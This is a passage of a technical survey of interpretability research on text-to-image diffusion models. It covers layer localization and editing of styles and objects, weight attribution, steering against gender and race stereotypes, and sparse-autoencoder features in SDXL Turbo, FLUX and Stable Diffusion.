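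Five people rated how much the images changed in 132 pairs from all the models except DeepFloyd, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (maximal change). The paper reports that 92.58% of ratings confirmed an effect, but this counts every rating above 1, and the ratings varied more than that figure suggests.

| Attribute | Ratings of 2 or more | Ratings of 4 or 5 | Ratings of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
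| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

Changing the prompt in a few layers replaced most facts and many objects, but usually only weakened a style. The rest of the style must have come through other layers.

### Editing the controlling layers

LocoEdit changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers that LocoGen finds, using the same kind of closed-form solution as DiffQuickFix. After the edit, the layers' output for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" is similar to their earlier output for the same prompt without the artist.

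The edits worked in both versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenJourney and SDXL, although removing styles lowered the CLIP score less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as DiffQuickFix at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at removing objects. Its side effects were small. On 320 unrelated prompts, the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing. After a style edit it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix, and after an object edit it was 29.40 and 29.32, respectively. In a few example images, editing all the cross-attention layers worked less well than editing only those LocoGen had found.

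In DeepFloyd, however, the edits produced pictures that didn't match the prompt, even though LocoGen had found controlling layers. LocoEdit changes how the layers respond to the subject's last token, but T5 also places information about the subject in other tokens, so the edit misses part of the signal that reaches those layers.

Basu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons within the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the artist's style, but switching off 100 also reduced image quality. The prompts used to choose the neurons included the test prompts, so the experiment does not show how well the choice carries over to new prompts.

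### Blocks in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the search to PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, a smaller transformer with ten blocks. Testing every window of blocks is slow in a large model, so they rank the blocks by how much the relevant words contribute to the image tokens. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ in one block is

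$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{h} A^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j W^h_o \Bigr\rVert ,$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. Unlike an attention map, this measure includes the value vectors.

Zarei and colleagues average the contributions over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, then select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages. To test the selection, they give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, they replace the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they run both prompts and copy the text activations from the neutral run into the selected blocks of the original prompt's run.

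The prompts cover 1,108 artists, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of unsafe content, 30 celebrities, 20 places and 40 animals. Information about these subjects was concentrated in a few of SANA's blocks and more spread out in PixArt-α. Using a neutral prompt in two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Removing characters, places and celebrities from FLUX's pictures generally required changing fewer blocks than removing animals.

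Painting styles also varied in how many blocks it took to remove them. Replacing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Their evidence is weak, because they grouped the artists by number of blocks and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work.

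Ranking blocks by their attention contribution is fast but imperfect. Zarei and colleagues compared it with a search of all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, including windows that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best window lowered the CLIP score for styles by 0.0232, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. Evidently, a block with a large attention contribution isn't always among the most important for the finished picture.

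They also used the ranking to choose which blocks to fine-tune. To remove a style from PixArt-α, they trained only five of its 28 blocks. This removed the style about as well as training the whole model and preserved other styles better. It also ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The comparison supports training fewer blocks, but it can't show that these five work better than another five would.

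### Attributing a concept to individual weights

A layer contains millions of weights, and some may promote a concept while others suppress it. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, therefore estimated the effect of each weight separately. Their method, CAD, starts from a number $J$ that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. For erasing a concept, $J$ is the squared difference between the model's noise estimate with the concept's name as the prompt and its estimate with an empty prompt. $J$ is zero when the name has no effect on the estimate.

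A direct test would set one weight to zero, measure the change in $J$, and repeat this for every weight. CAD approximates the result with a derivative:

$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\;\approx\; w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.2, removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. One forward and backward pass gives scores for all the weights. An earlier method, from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), instead fits a linear model to runs with random components removed. It needed 50,000 to 200,000 runs for each example it explained, which would be impractical for a generator that takes many steps to make one image. CAD's approximation is less reliable when many weights change at once, because their effects may interact.

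Nguyen and colleagues set the weights with the largest positive scores to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an image classifier to check for the erased object. The last two columns show the classifier's accuracy on the other objects.

| Erased object | Recognized before | Recognized after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer (a dog) | 93.8% | 1.4% | 76.4% | 71.9% |
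| French horn | 98.6% | 4.4% | 75.9% | 70.9% |
| Church | 76.2% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| Garbage truck | 85.6% | 3.8% | 77.4% | 63.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights. Their hypothesis predicts that removing these weights leaves other concepts unaffected, but removing them lowered accuracy on other objects by 5 to 14 percentage points, so some of the weights must have been useful for those objects too. They also report that removing weights with negative scores makes a concept more likely to appear, which suggests that part of the network normally suppresses it.

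UCE, a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers, preserved the other objects better than CAD did when erasing each of the four. But it erased two of them less completely, leaving 15.2% of churches and 15.6% of garbage trucks recognizable. *Empty SPACE* (2026) combines the two ideas. It repeatedly applies a closed-form update that replaces unwanted concepts with chosen substitutes, protects a list of other concepts, and makes the cross-attention matrices sparse (many entries are zero). Even if a sparse matrix blocks a concept, the original model may have stored that concept in many weights.

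### Layers that affect stereotypes

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that influence the gender and race of people in pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3. They used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but differed in either gender or race. They ran both prompts from the same noise and copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the first run into the second during the first 30% of the denoising schedule. They then measured how closely the second run's picture resembled the first's.

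The effects peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX, and were strongest at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues call these layers hubs. They infer from the attention patterns that early hubs set the coarse structure, middle hubs bring in the attribute from the text, and late hubs spread it across the image. These roles are less certain than the hubs' locations, because attention patterns alone aren't enough to determine what a layer contributes. FLUX's layer 26, for example, had a strong effect in the copying experiment but little attention activity.

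To reduce stereotypes, Chen and colleagues learned a steering vector for each hub and added it to the image tokens during the same early steps. They tested prompts for 100 occupations that didn't specify gender or race, and used a face classifier to estimate the mix of people in the pictures. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ among $k$ groups, their fairness score is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_i |p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)} .$$

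The score is 1 when groups have equal shares and 0 when only one group appears; a split of 90% men and 10% women scores 0.2. Steering raised the average score across gender, race and their combination from 0.128 to 0.548 in FLUX and from 0.148 to 0.582 in Stable Diffusion 3.

They also steered randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3.

| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
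|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Hub layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Intervening on the hubs worked best, but random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the hubs' improvement. Many layers can therefore influence these attributes.

Information about gender and race also spreads between parts of the network. When Stable Diffusion 3 was given a neutral prompt, its text activations quickly became more similar to those for the stereotyped version of the prompt. Steering only the image tokens moved the text activations away from the stereotyped version, so this information must pass from image to text as well as from text to image.

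### Controlling a style and storing it

A layer controls a style if changing the layer's input, output or weights changes the style in the picture. It stores the style if its weights hold the information needed to draw that style. A layer can control a style without storing it.

LocoGen tests only whether layers control the output. If two layers receive "a painting" instead of Van Gogh's name, his style can fade because less of the request for it reaches the rest of the U-Net. Weights in later convolution and self-attention layers may still hold everything needed to paint his brushstrokes. Similarly, the text encoder's first self-attention layer helps identify Van Gogh, but the encoder outputs only text vectors, which the U-Net has to turn into brushstrokes.

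Successful edits don't prove that the edited layers store a concept either, even though they change weights. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit make one phrase produce the response that another phrase used to produce. This redirects the request for a style without deleting what the U-Net needs to fulfill it. Nguyen and colleagues cite several attacks that use specially designed prompts to recover erased concepts from fine-tuned models. No prompt could do this if the only store of a concept had been removed, so at least some of those models still contained the concepts.

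The evidence for localized control is strong in several models. Two to five adjacent cross-attention layers can change many objects and facts in Stable Diffusion and SDXL, and four blocks are enough to remove most of the tested artists' styles from PixArt-α. The hubs in Stable Diffusion 3 also work better than random layers. Control is less localized for Van Gogh's style in PixArt-α and for animals in FLUX. In DeepFloyd, the location of control varies by prompt.

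The evidence for distributed storage is less direct. Many U-Net layers could restore a corrupted attribute in causal tracing, but some may only have passed it on. CAD comes closest to testing storage because it deletes weights, and the resulting damage to other objects suggests that concepts share many of them. But deleting a weight could erase churches even if that weight only helped transmit the request for a church and played no part in drawing it.

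Evidence from language models is also a reason not to infer from causal tracing where a model stores information. Hase and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that they could change stored facts by editing layers that tracing had not selected. Finding a controlling layer may be enough for a developer who wants ordinary prompts to stop producing a style, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer produce it.

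## Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

Finding the layers that control a style doesn't show what else those layers add to the picture. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break down the output of four parts of SDXL Turbo into thousands of features, then changed those features to see how the image changed. They expanded the paper for NeurIPS in 2025. They describe their work as the first to use SAEs to interpret text-to-image diffusion models, although Ijishakin and colleagues also trained SAEs on a diffusion model's bottleneck in 2024.

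### Choosing the model and the blocks

SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL retrained to produce an image in one to four steps. With a single step, each layer runs once per image, so there is one set of activations to explain instead of dozens. By default, the model also runs without classifier-free guidance, which would add a second pass. Surkov and colleagues found the model convenient because it is relatively compact and its U-Net divides naturally into a few parts.

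Eleven of these parts are transformer blocks, stacks of self-attention, cross-attention and MLP layers through which the prompt enters the network. Surkov and colleagues chose four of them by removing each block's contribution in turn and looking at how the images from five prompts changed. The four are down.2.1 in the shrinking half of the U-Net, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half. The researchers later repeated the test on 20 prompts and measured the change with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the activations of an image-recognition network, which is 0 for identical images. Removing any one of the four chosen blocks gave values of 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.28 for any one of the other seven.

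Removing some convolutional blocks, which have no attention layers, had even larger effects. Removing the last one gave an LPIPS of 0.85. Surkov and colleagues left these blocks to future work, so the features they found cover only part of what shapes the picture.

A transformer block outputs its input plus an update. Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs on the update alone because they wanted to know what each block contributes. The full output also contains what earlier parts of the network computed. If an earlier block had already added information about a sloth, an SAE trained on the full output could learn a sloth feature even if the current block added nothing about sloths.

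### Training the dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written image captions. The four blocks work on a 16 × 16 grid, so each prompt gave 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers per block. Across all prompts, that made 384 million vectors per block. Each block has its own SAE, which usually has 5,120 features and processes each grid position separately. An extra loss term trains features that have stopped firing, and none remained unused at the end.

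They tried values from 5 to 160 for $k$, the number of features that can be active at one position. They used $k = 10$ to study single features closely and $k = 160$ for their editing benchmark. The table covers the SAEs with 5,120 features and shows how much of the variance in the updates they reproduced at $k = 10$ and $k = 20$. The last column shows how much the picture changed when the reconstruction replaced the original update.

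| Block | LPIPS with the update removed | Explained variance, $k=10$ | Explained variance, $k=20$ | LPIPS with the reconstruction, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.51 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 0.35 | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 0.40 | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 0.52 | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.15 |

With ten active features, the SAEs leave between a quarter and two fifths of the variance unexplained. Surkov and colleagues describe the resulting image changes as minor. But for down.2.1, replacing the update with its reconstruction changed the image about half as much as removing the update, although the two tests used different prompts. To keep reconstruction error out of their experiments, they add feature directions to the original update or subtract them from it.

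### Following a feature

For the test prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party", feature 3119 was among the nine most active features in down.2.1. It fired on chains of lights in the image's background. Across the training prompts, the images in which it was most active showed party decorations in general, so Surkov and colleagues gave it that broader description.

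To turn a feature up or down, they multiply its existing activity. If $S_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at grid position $(i,j)$ and $f$ is its direction, the new update is

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S_{ij}\, f ,$$

where $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the original update. With $\beta = -6$, some of the lights disappeared. With $\beta = 6$, the most active features in this block generally strengthened the matching parts of the scene and sometimes changed them.

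Setting $\beta$ to −1 would cancel the feature. At −6, its contribution points in the opposite direction and is five times its original size. SAE activations are never negative, so the feature never takes such a value during ordinary generation. The missing lights show that the direction affects them, but setting the feature to zero might have had a weaker effect.

Surkov and colleagues also activated features with an empty prompt. They replaced the block's whole update with a single feature at every position, scaled to make up for the missing features. Features in down.2.1 often produced objects related to their descriptions. The rest of the network still contributed to these pictures, which otherwise resembled a green and brown painting of nature.

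To paint a feature into a region, a user draws a mask by hand, and the program adds the feature only inside the mask, at a chosen strength. Surkov and colleagues applied feature 4977 of up.0.1, which produces a tiger-like texture, to a pirate's face and to a cat, leaving out the cat's ears. They also painted several up.0.1 features into one picture in succession, and each changed the texture of its region while the rest of the image stayed much the same.

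### Composition, detail and style

Surkov and colleagues propose that the down.2.1 block sets the overall composition, mid.0 represents more abstract information, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 adds color, texture and style. SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, and the first tests supported these names. Removing down.2.1's update changed the size, orientation and framing of objects. Removing up.0.1's update took away most colors and textures. Removing up.0.0's update left the composition mostly intact but took away local details.

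The most active features for the sloth prompt followed a similar pattern. In down.2.1, several corresponded to phrases such as "wearing a tuxedo". In up.0.0, the features fired on collars, suit buttons and the lower jaws of animals. In up.0.1, many affected shadows, glowing lights or the color of the animal's hair. In mid.0, some marked positions, such as the lower right of a face or the left edge of the main object, but changing these features had little visible effect.

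According to the project's website, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, activations are scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1 and more concentrated in the other two blocks. Where a feature activates doesn't necessarily show how widely it affects the image, so Surkov and colleagues also measured the effects of changing features. The table gives averages over features, and the last two columns compare images before and after an intervention with $\beta = 10$.

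| Block | Similarity to "texture" | Color variation in active regions | Pixel change inside active regions | Pixel change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 34.7 |

The similarity to "texture" is a CLIP score for the pictures made with an empty prompt. Real photographs of textures scored 0.18 on it and random generated images 0.13. Color variation measures how far the pixels that activate a feature are from that feature's average color. On this scale and on the one for pixel changes, the largest possible value is 765. (The caption of the paper's table reverses "inside" and "outside", but its text reports that features in the two "up" blocks act mainly inside their active regions.)

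Features in up.0.1 have the highest texture score, the most uniform colors and the most local effects. Features in down.2.1 change the rest of the picture almost as much as the active region, which is consistent with a role in composition. These measurements support a contrast between the two blocks, but they do not clearly separate "detail" from "style". Features in up.0.0 also affect mainly the active region, and Surkov and colleagues think they often need relevant features in other blocks to work.

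The paper compares this order with earlier findings on multi-step models, where layout forms first, then content, and finally material and style. SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar progression from block to block within its single step.

### Checking more than a few examples

With 20,480 features to choose from, researchers could easily find some that look meaningful. To guard against this, Surkov and colleagues also show the first and last features in each dictionary, which amount to a random sample because training starts from random values.

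The researchers also used CLIP to measure how similar each feature's images are. For every feature, they compared ten random images from the 5% that activated it most. The average similarity ranged from 0.70 in mid.0 to 0.76 in down.2.1, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The SAE features are therefore more consistent than neurons on average, but this test includes only images with strong activation, so a feature could still respond weakly to many unrelated things.

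GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature in down.2.1. It received five unrelated images, a series of images in which the feature's activation gradually rose, and the five images that activated the feature most. It also received copies of the activating images with the inactive areas hidden. It described feature 0 as "Organizational/storage items for documents and office supplies", while Surkov and colleagues call it "folders" in their conference slides.

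To test the descriptions, they generated new images from the 100 LAION-COCO prompts closest in meaning to each one. The described feature fired somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for the random baseline. It covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40% of them, compared with 0.3% for the baseline. Where the feature didn't fire, its description may have been too broad, or SDXL Turbo may have failed to draw what the prompt requested.

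They then compared the descriptions with the empty-prompt pictures, which GPT-4o had not received. The CLIP similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the images that activated the features most and 0.12 for random images. This is good evidence that many features in down.2.1 can produce roughly what GPT-4o described. The other three blocks lack equivalent evidence because GPT-4o's descriptions of their subtler features were unsatisfactory.

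### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues also built an editing benchmark, RIEBench, which chooses features automatically. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a bird standing on top of a rock" and "a leopard standing on top of a rock". The goal is to make the bird picture more like the leopard picture by transferring features:

1. SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same noise, and the program stores the features' activations.
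2. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, marks the bird in one image and the leopard in the other.
3. The program ranks the features by how much more active they are on the leopard than on the bird.
4. The model generates the bird picture again while the program adds the features most typical of the leopard and subtracts those most typical of the bird.

For each feature $\rho$, the ranking uses the score

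$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{leopard}}}{\sum_{r} s_{r}^{\text{leopard}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bird}}}{\sum_{r} s_{r}^{\text{bird}}},$$

where $s_\rho$ is the feature's average activation over the marked region and the denoising steps, and the sums run over all features in the same block. For example, suppose a spotted-fur feature accounts for 6% of the total activation on the leopard and 1% on the bird. Its score is 0.05, so the program is likely to add it. A feather feature that accounts for 0% and 8% has a score of −0.08, so the program is likely to subtract it. A feature with equal shares stays near the middle of the ranking.

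The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples in each of nine categories and discarded those with unsuitable images or marked regions, which left 296. They measured how much the edited image differed from the original (LPIPS) and how much closer it came to the new prompt (the increase in CLIP similarity). A good edit matches the new prompt better without changing the image more than necessary.

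They compared three methods. The first transfers 40 to 640 SAE features. The second transfers between 12,800 and all 204,800 neurons from the MLP layers of the same blocks. The third is plain steering, which adds the average update from the leopard's region and subtracts the average update from the bird's.

SAE features and steering worked better than neurons for changing content, color, material and style, but neurons worked better for changing objects when larger changes to the picture were acceptable. The methods performed about equally well in the remaining categories. None could reliably change a pose. Each method adds the same update throughout a region, which is poorly suited to moving a leg or turning a body. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

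Edits made with SAE features were not clearly better than those made with plain steering. This is partly due to the design of the comparison, since transferring more features brings the result closer to steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The main benefit of SAE features is that researchers can inspect each one, and a few hundred or fewer can produce edits that would otherwise take many thousands of neurons. But this large difference in number is partly because the SAEs allow only 160 active features per position in each block, while the neurons have no such limit.

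RIEBench provides another test of specialization, based on how often the ranking selects features from each block. The ranking selected features from up.0.1 most often for changes of color, material, background and style, and features from up.0.0 most often for adding, deleting or changing objects and for changing content or pose. It selected few from mid.0 and, to the surprise of Surkov and colleagues, few from down.2.1.

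The design of the benchmark may explain the result for down.2.1. The two images share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions are probably similar and composition features would differ little between them. The ranking also counts differences in activity, which don't measure how much each block contributed to the finished edit.

RIEBench also needs a picture with the desired change before it can choose the features, so someone who wanted a leopard on a rock would already have that picture. Surkov and colleagues use the benchmark to test the features, since an edit succeeds only if the chosen features respond to the leopard, represent little else and affect the image. For practical editing, they offer a program called SAEPaint. Users generate any picture likely to contain what they want, see which features are active where it appears, and paint one of them into another image.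 This doesn't require a matched pair, but users still need an example or a reliable description.

The benchmark also uses the same pair of images to choose and test the features. The results show that the features account for much of the difference between those two images, but a feature chosen from one image of a leopard may not work as well on a different scene.

### Transfer to more denoising steps

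Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on images made in a single step, but RIEBench uses SDXL Turbo with four steps. Its results therefore show that the features still work when the model takes more steps.

The SAEs were also applied, without retraining, to the original SDXL with 20 steps, and their explained variance remained high throughout denoising in 100 generated images. The set of active features changed quickly at first, then stayed similar from one step to the next. The features also transferred to a finer grid, since the activation grids for SDXL had four times as many positions as those for Turbo.

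Changing the features in SDXL had similar effects to changing them in Turbo. For instance, feature 2301 of down.2.1 made pictures look more "evil" in both. Interventions that started later preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1 became effective later than those from down.2.1. However, this evidence consists of examples, and Surkov and colleagues did not report RIEBench scores for the original SDXL.

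SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, so the effect of adding a feature depends on which pass researchers add it to. Suppose the feature shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ and the guidance scale is 8. Adding the feature to both passes then shifts the final estimate by only $\delta$. Adding it to the prompted pass alone gives a shift of $8\delta$, and also subtracting it from the unprompted pass gives $15\delta$. This assumes the feature has the same effect in both passes, but it fits what Surkov and colleagues found. The tiger texture was invisible when they added it to both passes, even at twice the strength. It appeared when they added it only to the prompted pass, and worked best when they also subtracted it from the unprompted pass.

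The transfer probably succeeds because SDXL Turbo was made from SDXL and still represents many things the same way. Surkov and colleagues expect the SAEs to work on most of the thousands of other SDXL versions that users have published, but they did not test this.

### FLUX.1 [schnell]

FLUX.1 has a different architecture, so it needed a new SAE. Surkov and colleagues trained one on layer 18 (counting from zero) of the [schnell] version, again with a single denoising step. This layer is the last double-stream block, and they used only its update to the image tokens. Layer 18 had larger activations than the other layers and strong effects in ablation, patching and steering tests. Chen and colleagues also found that influence on gender and race peaked at layer 18.

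Surkov and colleagues drew the training data from one million prompts and randomly kept a tenth of the 4,096 image tokens for each. The SAE has 12,288 features, of which 20 can be active at each token.

Changing the image through layer 18 alone required very large feature strengths. Adding the same feature to the output of every layer from 18 to 56 worked with small strengths and gave better results in seven of RIEBench's nine categories. Changing poses and deleting objects still failed. Surkov and colleagues suspect that the network's normalization layers handle many small additions better than a single large one. Plain steering also improved when they applied it to all these layers. Transferring neurons from layer 18 had no significant effect.

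These edits show that the SAE found directions that later layers can use. They are weaker evidence about what layer 18 normally does, because the most successful method also adds that layer's features to 38 other layers. The same features worked in FLUX.1 [schnell] with four steps and in FLUX.1 [dev] with 25, but Surkov and colleagues give only example images for these settings.

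## How sparse features change during denoising and how well they control images

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] learned from images made in a single denoising step, so they could not show how features change as an image forms. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, run for 50 steps. Other researchers have tested whether a feature that people can name also gives reliable control over the image.

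### A dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues recorded the updates from three transformer blocks of the U-Net at the first, middle and last steps for 200,000 prompts. One block is in the bottleneck, and the other two are the nearest on either side. The team then trained a separate SAE for each combination of block, step and guidance pass. Each SAE has 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 can be active at one grid position.

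With 20 active features, the SAEs for the prompted pass explained 60.5% to 65.3% of the variance at the first step but only 44.8% to 57.3% at the last. The SAEs therefore leave out a large part of what each block contributes, especially late in denoising.

To label the features without a language model, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 new prompts and had detection and segmentation models outline the objects. They labeled a feature "dog" if its active area overlapped the outline of a dog with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They then described each feature by the average Word2Vec vector of its labels. Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

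Most features each fired on regions with one kind of content, and several often fired on the same region. Some were active across the whole image and seemed to represent its style or setting. Others fired only at a particular corner or edge, regardless of the image's content. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses these position-based features to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful ones.

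The study compares whole dictionaries because a feature in the first step's dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the last step's. The average similarity between the word vectors of different features fell from 0.43 at the first step to 0.36 at the middle step and 0.34 at the last, so the features' meanings became more distinct during denoising.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

The labels can be used to predict where an object will appear. To locate a tree, for example, a program looks up the word vectors of the most active features at each grid position and marks the positions where these vectors are similar enough to the vector for "tree". Tinaz and colleagues did this for the nouns in 5,000 new prompts and compared the marked regions with automatically generated outlines of the objects in the finished images.

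At the first step, the bottleneck features gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's predicted image showed nothing recognizable yet. The prediction from these features is rough, since Tang and colleagues reached 0.21 on a different set of images just by marking the whole picture.

The sampler adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the finished image. The U-Net receives both in its first pass. Its features already show some layout at that point, so it seems to start by computing a coarse arrangement of objects.

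Accuracy rose by the middle step and then leveled off, partly because the automatic outlines were imperfect. Predicted regions were most accurate in the block in the enlarging half and least accurate in the bottleneck, which has an 8 × 8 grid. Features from the unprompted pass also showed the coarse layout, but less accurately. In one example, the predicted region for "church" left out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because more specific features were active there instead.

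### What edits change at each stage

These predictions show only a correlation, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features in the bottleneck. To move an object, they added its features inside one quarter of the grid and subtracted them elsewhere. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the block's update at position $(i,j)$, $S$ is the chosen quarter, and $C$ is the set of features labeled with the object, the new update is

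$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{inside } S,\\ \Delta_{ij}-\sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{outside } S.\end{cases}$$

Here $f_c$ is the direction of feature $c$, and the strength $\beta_{ij}$ is proportional to the overall SAE activity at position $(i, j)$. The style edit adds a single feature's direction at every position.

They made these changes during the first 40% of denoising, the next 40% or the last 20%. The placement test used ten objects and all four quarters, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The style test used 1,000 prompts and three features, for cartoons, paintings, and scenes with sea and sand. A style edit counted as successful if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept. LPIPS measures how much the edit changed the image.

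| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style, but its table gives them in this order.)

Edits early in denoising could move objects, but adding a style feature at that stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Style edits in the middle stage worked and left the layout in place. Adding "book" features to the upper left turned a teacup there into a book but did not move the large book already in the picture. Edits in the final stage changed only fine texture.

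Tinaz and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits by stage. For moving objects, they set it to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. They think early edits had to be strong because the U-Net's shortcuts and the unprompted pass carry information around the edited block. The gap between 80% and 35% therefore reflects a tenfold difference in strength as well as timing. Timing probably still matters, since the weaker middle-stage edits already distorted the picture without moving the object. Chefer and colleagues also found that later steps do not move objects.

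The success rates for style are lenient because they count any rise in similarity. The average rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. But part of this advantage may come from the choice of features. Tinaz and colleagues picked the style features by inspecting the middle step's dictionary, then matched them to features at the other steps by their word vectors, so a poor match could also make an edit at those steps fail.

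They expect diffusion transformers to develop in a similar way but did not test any.

### Layers and noise levels in other models

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) studied how much detail different layers represent. They added noise to real photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and averaged each layer's activations over the image. They then trained SAEs with 32 active features on these averages, along with small classifiers to identify each photograph's subject.

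The classifier identified pet breeds correctly 70.0% of the time using bottleneck activations and 88.6% using activations from the U-Net's second upsampling stage. It also reached 88.6% using activations from a middle block of DiT, a diffusion transformer. GPT-4o judged 47 of 100 SAE features from the second upsampling stage to be fine-grained, compared with 25 from the bottleneck. Many bottleneck features grouped pictures of animals in similar positions.

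Kim and colleagues measured how consistently each SAE feature picked out one class. They calculated the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten images that activated the feature most, so lower values should mean purer features. For pets, the second enlarging stage scored 8.6 and the bottleneck 9.5. On Caltech-101, a set of objects with more distinct shapes, the bottleneck scored lower, at 9.4 against 21.3 for the second enlarging stage.

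This measure is flawed because it depends on class numbers, which are arbitrary. A feature that confuses breeds 3 and 4 scores much better than one that confuses breeds 3 and 30. Ten pet pictures chosen at random from the dataset's 37 breeds would score about 10, not much worse than the actual features. The classifiers are stronger evidence that different layers represent different amounts of detail.

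The best noise level also depended on the task. On the scale from 0 to 1,000, features for pet breeds were purest at level 25 and features for Caltech-101 at level 200. The noisier image may favor coarse shapes, but Kim and colleagues did not establish why the best level differed. They also did not test whether changing a feature changes a generated image.

Training a new SAE for every step is expensive and makes features hard to follow. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead used one SAE for all steps of each layer in PixArt-α. Because the size and distribution of activations change during denoising, they first adjust each activation $x$ with numbers that depend on the step:

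$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale})+\text{shift}.$$

The scale and shift start at the values in PixArt's own normalization layers and are then updated during training. A loss term also encourages neighboring steps to have similar features.

This adjustment helped only a little. On new data, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the image tokens without the adjustment raised the similarity more, to 0.962.

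Huang and colleagues found features for distance, shadow, eagles and beaks, and saw the activations change most abruptly around the step when contours appeared. They also edited features to remove Rococo ornament from a building and to make a boy look older. They give these edits as examples, without success rates, and acknowledge that specialized editing methods still produce better images.

### Dictionaries for FLUX.1

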